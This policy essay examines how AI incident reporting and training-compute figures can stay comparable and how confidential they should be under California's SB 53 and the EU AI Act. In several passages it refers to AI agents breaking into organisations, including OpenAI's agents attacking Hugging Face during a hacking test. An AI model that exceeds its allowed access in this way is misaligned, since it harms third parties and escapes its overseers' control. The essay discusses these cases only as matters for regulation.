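California will probably soon change its definition of a reportable incident, because the senator who wrote SB 53 thinks the law should have covered the Hugging Face attack. If the legislature added unauthorised access to somebody else's computer system to the definition from 2028, the number of reports would rise even if models behaved exactly as before.

The state could keep a comparable series fairly easily. Developers already have to give the reasons that an event qualifies, but the form would need to require them to mark every part of the definition that applies, not just the easiest one to prove. Cal OES could then publish the number of reports that meet the original four-part definition alongside the number that meet only the new part. The first number would continue the old series without estimation.

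Extending the new series backwards would be harder. Officials could add the attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's three break-ins to a restated count for 2026, because the companies described them publicly. But that count would be a minimum, because nobody had a clear duty to report such events at the time and companies may not have disclosed others. A chart should show the restated figure as incomplete and start the trend in 2028.

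Delayed discovery creates a smaller problem, which is deciding which definition applies. American statisticians chose the ICD revision by the date of death, which they usually know. But in July, Anthropic found a break-in that had happened in April. If a new definition had taken effect in June, the company could have argued for either one. The definition in force on the day of discovery is more practical, since that is when the company has to decide whether to report. The form should still record when the event happened. Otherwise, if a company searches years of old logs, the incidents it finds will appear as a sudden peak in the year of the search.

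Double coding should require only one report from a company. If the report gives a full account of what happened, officials can classify it under both the old and new systems. This works only if they keep the original accounts, not just the totals. Sidhu and colleagues think several taxonomies can usefully coexist, so a report can keep its old label when it gets a new one.

### A compute series kept by stage

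Training compute is easier to restate than incidents if developers keep a figure for each stage. The hypothetical model from the earlier sections used 9.5×10^24 FLOP under the EU's current counting rule. Suppose its developer trains a successor two years later using the same teacher model, and the discarded branches for both models were rival versions of the final model.

| Stage | First model, FLOP | Successor, FLOP |
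|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6×10^24 | 8×10^24 |
| Private synthetic data | 1.5×10^24 | 4×10^24 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2×10^24 | 1.2×10^25 |
| Discarded branches | 5×10^24 | 3×10^24 |
| Training the teacher | 2×10^25 | 2×10^25 |
| **Total, current EU rule** | **9.5×10^24** | **2.4×10^25** |
| **Total with branches added** | **1.45×10^25** | **2.7×10^25** |
| **Total with branches and teacher added** | **3.45×10^25** | **4.7×10^25** |

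If the Commission switched from the current rule to the widest one, which counts everything, between the two models, and the record held only totals, compute would seem to have grown almost fivefold, from 9.5×10^24 to 4.7×10^25. It grew about 2.5 times under the current rule and only 1.4 times under the widest. Both of these figures are correct because each applies the same rule to both models, while the fivefold figure compares totals counted under different rules.

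Each model's total needs its own recalculation when the rule changes, because a single comparability ratio wouldn't fit both models. Moving to the widest rule multiplies the first model's total by 3.6 and the successor's by just under 2, because the same teacher model's compute is a smaller share of the successor's larger total. Each recalculation takes a minute if the compute for each stage is on file.

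This is another reason to give the branches and the teacher their own lines outside the total. The developer should also keep the underlying quantities: parameters, tokens, chip-hours and the number format. They make it possible to correct for a mistake in the method as well as a change in the rule. For example, if a company wrongly counted all the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model, an official could put the right number into the formula without asking for a new report.

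Stage names can also become outdated. Reinforcement learning was a minor item a few years ago, and some future method may not fit under any current heading. The developer should then add a line instead of broadening an old one, and say which line would previously have included that work. If developers begin to train models continuously, so that pre-training has no clear end, the authority will have to mark a break. A change in the threshold causes another kind of break, since models that no longer have to be reported disappear from the record, as the missing police forces did.

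### What current AI formats provide

Few existing AI reporting formats are ready for a change of version. The template by Sidhu and colleagues has fields for the report type, incident number and submission date, but none for the version of the form. An analyst could work out the version from the date if the authority published a list of changes, but not during an overlap, when two versions are in use. The nine items in the EU's Code of Practice and the four in the state laws don't include a version either.

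Standards bodies handle format changes better because they have routines for them. ETSI gives each edition of a specification a version number, and ISO reviews its published standards at least every five years. The ISO standard on incident reports, once finished, should therefore have a dated edition and regular reviews, though five years is a long time in this field. The AI Incident Database puts a version number in the name of one of its taxonomies, "CSETv1", so readers can tell which set of categories an editor used even if a second version follows.

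The laws provide for some revision, but mostly not of the things that matter for keeping reports comparable. California's yearly review doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident. The AI Act has the AI Office encourage reviews of its codes of practice where appropriate. New York's rule-making power makes it the most flexible of the three states, but also the most likely to create breaks in the record. None of these procedures requires anyone to code cases under both the old and new definitions, or to restate old figures, when a definition changes.

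Adding a version field to each form would be the easiest improvement. It would be worth doing while the archives are still small enough for officials to label existing reports by hand.

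## How much detail to report, and who may see it

Full written accounts of incidents and a compute figure for each training stage make a record easier to revise later, but they also put more sensitive material into government files. A developer may withhold a detail to protect a trade secret, its users' privacy or information about a security weakness, or because it fears a lawsuit or bad publicity. These concerns need different remedies. For example, strict limits on who can read a report do little for a company that fears a fine from the agency reading it, and legal immunity doesn't protect the report from hackers.

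### Five reasons for holding details back

Training compute can be a trade secret, which is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it. A rival that knows how much compute a model took can compare it with the model's test scores to see how efficient the developer's methods are, and can estimate what the developer spent. A breakdown by training stage reveals more than the total, because the share used for reinforcement learning hints at how the model was trained. The name of a teacher model is a similar hint.

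Harmless-looking numbers can also combine. Suppose the hypothetical company from the earlier sections published its pre-training compute, 6×10^24 FLOP, and the size of its model, 100 billion parameters. Anyone could then work out how much data it used:

6×10^24 ÷ (6 × 10^11) = 10^13 tokens

An official deciding what to publish therefore has to consider a report's fields together. But these secrets lose value quickly, because training methods improve so fast that a two-year-old compute figure is of little use to a rival.

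Security is a stronger reason for secrecy, since attackers can learn methods from an incident report. A report on stolen weights might describe the software flaw the thief used, and other developers may run the same software. Those developers need the details most before engineers fix the flaw, which is also when the details are most dangerous. They should get the details at once, and the public should get them after the fix. Working instructions for a weapon, however, never become safe to publish. If a model helped someone with a pathogen, only a few specialists should ever see the conversation, and other developers need to know only what kind of request got past the safeguards.

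Users tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and crimes, so the logs behind an incident report may be very private. Analysts rarely need to know who the user was, so the company can usually remove identities before it files the report and keep the original for investigators. However, a description of an unusual illness may identify a patient even without a name.

Other fields are sensitive because they could expose the company to liability, mainly the cause of the incident and what the company knew beforehand. A claimant's lawyer would look for facts like OpenAI's alert of 27 June, which came three weeks before the company connected its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. Keeping such facts secret is a poor remedy because injured people may need them to bring a claim. A rule on how courts and regulators may use the report addresses the company's fear of liability more directly.

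Reputation is the weakest of the five, because a hospital choosing between two chatbots has a legitimate interest in knowing which one has hurt patients. Fear of reputational damage still affects what companies report, and it is partly reasonable, because a developer that looks harder for incidents will find more of them.

| Reason | Sensitive fields | For how long | Who could see them meanwhile |
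|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Exact compute, stages, model size, teacher model | About two years | Regulator, auditor |
| Security, software flaws | How the attacker got in | Until the repair | Regulator, companies with the same flaw |
| Security, weapons | Requests and answers | Indefinitely | Specialist officials |
| Privacy | Names, conversations, health details | Indefinitely | The company, investigators who need them |
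| Liability | Cause; what the company knew and when | Until claims expire or end | Regulator; courts, under rules of evidence |
| Reputation | Company name, number of incidents | No good reason for a fixed period | Regulator; other developers, without the name |

The periods are suggestions, and no current law sets them.

### Different details for different readers

The most useful proposal for dividing information between readers comes from Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*. They call it differential disclosure, and it has three categories:

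- **Development and deployment.** This includes training runs, compute, data, methods and expected uses. Only governments receive it.
- **Risks and harms.** This includes test results, incidents, near misses and dangerous capabilities. Governments, other developers and independent experts receive it.
- **Mitigations.** This includes safeguards, security standards and internal reviews, along with cases where they failed. The same three groups receive it.

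An incident report sent to a rival would describe the hazardous use but leave out the model's architecture, training methods, compute and data. A company could also limit disclosure within government, for example by reporting a biological capability only to the bodies that need to know.

Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers receive information only if they contribute some, which they call reciprocity. This gives companies a reason to join and stops others from benefiting without contributing. For a voluntary scheme, they also suggest a kind of bond, which each company would pay up front and get back gradually as it takes part in good faith. That would address developers' worry about being the only one to report failures.

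They propose anonymised reporting as a separate protection. Other developers and the experts would get some reports without the company's name, while a government that can keep the information secure would get the name too. They acknowledge that readers may recognise a company from the tests it ran. This will happen often because there are so few frontier developers. For example, after OpenAI's announcement, any reader would have recognised the company in an anonymised report about 700 agents that attacked a model-hosting company during a hacking test.

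The categories can overlap. Kolt and colleagues point out that a technique for aligning a model can be both a capability and a safeguard. Their cybersecurity examples are harder to reconcile. They would send a list of known vulnerabilities only to governments, but would also send other developers a complete report on stolen weights, which would presumably describe the vulnerability that allowed the theft. A better test for who may see details of a vulnerability is whether they have the same flaw to fix.

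The scheme does not include the public. Experts from universities and civil society would partly represent it, but organisers would choose them partly for their ability to keep information secure. Two of the ten authors worked at Google DeepMind and Kolt did the work there, which is relevant because the proposal would withhold information about compute from both competitors and the public. Still, dividing information by what each reader can do with it is sound, and a public tier would be easy to add.

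European law already has tiers of disclosure for general-purpose models. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes how sensitive information goes to narrower audiences under confidentiality. Companies that build on a model get information to help them do so, and the public gets a summary of the training content. Neither of these two tiers is designed for rival developers, who often have the most use for news of a failure.

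### Delays, totals and auditors

Delayed publication is the only one of these remedies that eventually gives the public everything. It works for compute figures and repaired software flaws, which become less sensitive over time, but not for private conversations or instructions for making weapons. It also doesn't help a hospital that needs a warning today. A company could prolong the delay by claiming that a repair is unfinished, so the release date should be set in advance and extended only for stated reasons.

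Anonymised totals protect a company's name but work badly when few companies report. If only two developers file reports in a state and the annual summary gives a total of seven incidents, a developer that filed two knows that its rival filed five. Statistical offices often withhold a business total when only one or two firms contributed to it, but an AI authority that did the same might have little left to publish. Totals also leave out the usage figures and detection methods needed for a fair comparison.

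An independent auditor can read all of a developer's records and publish only a conclusion, for example that they support its compute figure. This protects the developer's secrets while giving outsiders more than its word to rely on. The audit's value depends on who decides what the auditor can examine. OpenAI chose which week the outside reviewers of the Hugging Face attack could examine, but a regulator should make that choice.

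California considered compulsory audits but dropped them. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required a third party to check each year whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The enacted law instead requires large developers to publish the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model's catastrophic risks, so a developer that used none can comply by saying so.

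### A compute figure in bands

Reporting a range instead of an exact number sounds like a cheap compromise, and for some purposes it is. Half an order of magnitude is a factor of √10, or about 3.16. Bands of that width that start at a power of ten would look like this:

| Band, FLOP | Example |
|---|---|
| 10^24 to 3.16×10^24 | |
| 3.16×10^24 to 10^25 | The hypothetical model, 9.5×10^24 |
| 10^25 to 3.16×10^25 | Its successor, 2.4×10^25 |
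| 3.16×10^25 to 10^26 | |
| 10^26 to 3.16×10^26 | |

A regulator could still apply both of the main legal thresholds, because 10^25 and 10^26 are edges of bands. If a band of the same width were centred on 10^25 instead, it would run from 5.6×10^24 to 1.78×10^25, and the regulator could not tell whether a company in it was above the European threshold.

Reporting only a band would make other decisions harder. The hypothetical model is 5% below the European threshold and deserves a closer look, while a model at 4×10^24 FLOP is clearly below it, yet developers would report the same band for both. Bands would cause more trouble for the EU's rule on modified models, which depends on whether a company added more than a third of the original compute. If the original's band is 10^25 to 3.16×10^25 FLOP, a third is anywhere from 3.3×10^24 to 1.05×10^25, so officials couldn't tell whether a company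 that added 5×10^24 had exceeded it. They also couldn't apply a new threshold of, say, 2×10^25 to existing models without asking for the figures again.

Researchers lose more information when compute is reported in bands. The successor used about 2.5 times as much compute as the first model, but researchers can tell from the bands only that the increase was between almost nothing and tenfold.

Reporting compute in bands also makes estimates of efficiency much less precise, and efficiency is the main thing that compute figures could help researchers measure. Suppose one model uses 2×10^25 FLOP, and two years later another reaches the same test scores with 2.2×10^24. The compute needed has fallen ninefold, or threefold a year. With only the bands, a researcher would know that the fall was between 3.16-fold and 31.6-fold, or between 1.8-fold and 5.6-fold a year. Forecasts for the next two years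 based on those two rates would differ by a factor of ten.

Bands obscure long-term trends less. Suppose the compute used in the largest runs grows fourfold a year for five years, from 2×10^24 to about 2×10^27 FLOP. The bands containing those two figures imply yearly growth of between 3.2-fold and 5-fold, which is rough but usable, and data on more models in between would narrow it. Bands also lose less precision than they seem to, because the "exact" figures they replace are themselves estimates. If an estimate is accurate to within 30%, the top of its range is already 1.86 times the bottom, compared with 3.16 times for a band.

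The sensible arrangement is to give the regulator the estimate with its error range, publish the band when the model comes out, and publish the estimate two years later. Researchers who need the estimates sooner could work with them under supervision. Some statistical offices already let approved researchers analyse confidential business records on secure systems and release only results that officials have checked. This would suit studies of efficiency, which need data on many models but can report their results without naming them.

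### What the law protects

Article 78 of the EU AI Act covers confidentiality. The European Commission's *Recital 167* states that everyone involved in applying the Act should respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain. The interests to be protected include trade secrets, public and national security, the integrity of legal proceedings and "the effective implementation of this Regulation".

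Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 requires regulators to show that disclosure is strictly necessary, a standard the Act leaves undefined, but lets companies claim a trade secret with very little evidence. If the rule works that way in practice, companies will label almost everything a trade secret, since they lose nothing by doing so.

The criticism probably overstates the problem for compute, because a developer whose model crosses the European threshold has to give the Commission information supporting the figure, even if the figure is secret. The criticism is more convincing about what officials may pass on or publish. The recital helps them somewhat by listing enforcement alongside trade secrets, but it doesn't settle what happens when the two conflict.

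The Commission has also tried to reduce the fear of liability. According to the firm act legal, the Commission makes clear that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The firm compares this with Europe's data breach rules, under which a notification doesn't automatically lead to a penalty, but it doubts whether the principle will hold in practice. The protection is narrow in any case, because the Commission's statement doesn't stop an official from concluding from the facts in a report that the developer broke the law.

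California treats published documents and confidential reports differently. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer may redact its published safety documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but not to avoid bad publicity or lawsuits. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

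Incident reports have broader protection, because the act exempts them completely from public-records requests. The state constitution requires lawmakers to justify such a limit, and the California Legislature said the reports might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Both are good reasons in the first weeks. But the exemption has no end date, so a report on a flaw that engineers fixed in 2026 would still be exempt in 2036. It also covers the whole report, including parts that were never dangerous.

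The state may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies after "strongly" considering the risks to secrets and security. The public will see only the anonymised annual summary, which California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists as first due on 1 January 2027. Cal OES must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If few incidents qualify, these restrictions may leave very little in the summary.

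None of this gives a company immunity. The public-records exemption stops a journalist from getting the report from Cal OES, but it wouldn't by itself stop an injured person from asking a court for the company's own records.

### What aviation gives people who report

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System goes further. It began after a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia in December 1974, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood a similar instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration started a reporting programme in 1975 and then had NASA run it, because pilots were unlikely to confide in the agency that could suspend their licences.

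A pilot who breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension only if the breach was inadvertent, involved no crime or accident, and was the pilot's first in five years. Even when the regulator waives the penalty, it can still use evidence other than the report to find that the pilot broke the rule.

The number of reports shows that people use the system, and NASA has passed on many warnings about hazards such as confusing charts and procedures. It is much harder to say how many accidents this has prevented, because better aircraft, training and warning equipment also made flying safer over the same decades. The reports can't show how common a hazard is either, because they come from people who chose to write in. Identity theft complaints fell where firms had to report data breaches. That is more direct evidence for accountability than there is for protected reporting,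 although it comes from a different field.

Pilots also differ from AI companies in that they report their own mistakes, have their lives at stake, and depend on a licence that a regulator can suspend. If a large developer received the same protection, it could avoid any penalty by filing a report. Most of the protection should therefore go to individual staff. The engineer who advised in June that OpenAI's test could continue might explain that advice more frankly to a neutral body than to a manager.

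California's protections for employees don't quite do this. They cover staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Those employees can go to the attorney general or federal authorities if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act or poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. These provisions add nothing for an engineer who wants to describe an honest mistake that poses no such danger.

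For companies, a narrower protection makes sense. If a company reports an incident promptly and honestly, officials shouldn't use the report as evidence to penalise it for that incident, but they should still be able to prove the case from logs and witnesses. The company should lose this protection if it acted deliberately, reported late or lied. Injured people should still be able to sue. Kolt and colleagues similarly combine safe harbours, which shield companies from liability arising from taking part, with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting.

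California's penalties are too small to ensure that companies report. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large frontier developer's revenue. A company that expects to lose a major customer by reporting might find it cheaper to stay silent. Smaller frontier developers also have to report, but the act sets no fine for them if they don't.

### What developers publish now

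The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best regular measure of how much AI companies disclose to the public. Each edition scores companies on 100 indicators. The latest, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), found an average score of 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of the first edition in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest ever, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

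Training compute is one of the topics companies disclose least about. The index now has separate indicators for the compute used in the final training run and for all the compute used to build the model, including experiments. It also covers which other models the company derived its model from, and disclosing this would reveal any teacher model. New indicators cover whether companies disclose major security incidents and misuse.

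The 17-point fall is a good example of a break in series. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* notes that the 2025 edition was the first to update the original indicators, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) adds that the team made several of them stricter. A company could therefore lose points without publishing any less.

The list of companies also changed. Four of the 13 were new. xAI and Midjourney scored 14 points each, and DeepSeek and Alibaba must average about 30, given the group averages Wan and colleagues report. Without these four, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so the change in membership may explain roughly half of the fall. This comparison is still imperfect because the 2025 edition left out five companies that were in the 2024 edition.

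The third change was in who prepared the reports. In 2024 every company submitted its own, but in 2025 the researchers had to gather the information themselves for six of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and Mistral. Companies that prepare their own reports score considerably higher, so some of Mistral's 37-point fall may reflect a decision not to take part. That is also a kind of secrecy, but it differs from deleting a figure. Scoring a few companies under both the old and new indicators would show how much the change in criteria affects the scores.

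One decline in disclosure doesn't depend on any of these changes. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed its model's compute (6.00×10^23 FLOP), energy use and carbon emissions. In 2025 it disclosed none of them. AI21 was still one of the three most transparent companies in the index, so even a company with a good record can stop publishing compute when nothing obliges it to continue.

The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but see little reward for a high one. IBM's score shows that a large company can disclose nearly everything the index covers. It is weaker evidence about companies competing to build the most capable model, because IBM sells mainly to businesses, and such companies generally score higher.

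The index measures only what the public can see, so a developer's score would fall if it published less each year, even if it sent more to the AI Office.

### Where secrecy does the most damage

Opponents of secrecy often cite the public's right to know, but a more practical argument is that outsiders need to check the regulator as well as the company. A Cal OES official said in August that the Hugging Face attack didn't meet the state's reporting threshold. Lawyers and legislators could dispute that only because the companies had published what happened. Public accounts also reach people officials wouldn't think to tell, as OpenAI's account reached Anthropic.

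The best argument against disclosure is that it may discourage testing, though trade secrets get the most attention. Kolt and colleagues warn that if companies must disclose the results of safety tests, some may avoid rigorous tests. Even the regulator would then know less, because a company that doesn't look for dangerous behaviour has nothing to report. Opponents can also point out that officials who withhold a document can still publish it later, but can't undo publication. A government archive of unrepaired flaws would also attract attackers, and after a summer in which AI agents broke into several organisations, nobody should assume that it would stay secure.

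The concern that reporting will discourage testing is serious. Requiring a minimum set of tests addresses it better than hiding results, because a company that fears its regulator would still have a reason not to look for problems even if the public never saw its results. The risk of leaks justifies letting very few people see attack methods and weapons conversations. It is a weak reason to hide the company's name, the date, the type of harm or a two-year-old compute figure, because none of these would help someone carry out an attack.

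Incident reports should therefore have two parts from the start. The first would hold the basic facts and become public after a short fixed period, such as 60 days, unless an official extends it in writing. The second would hold the technical and personal details, and the company would give a reason and an expiry date for each passage it wants withheld. California already requires developers to give a reason when they redact a published document. Doing the same in a confidential report would take the company a few more minutes, and officials reading it years later would know why each passage was secret.
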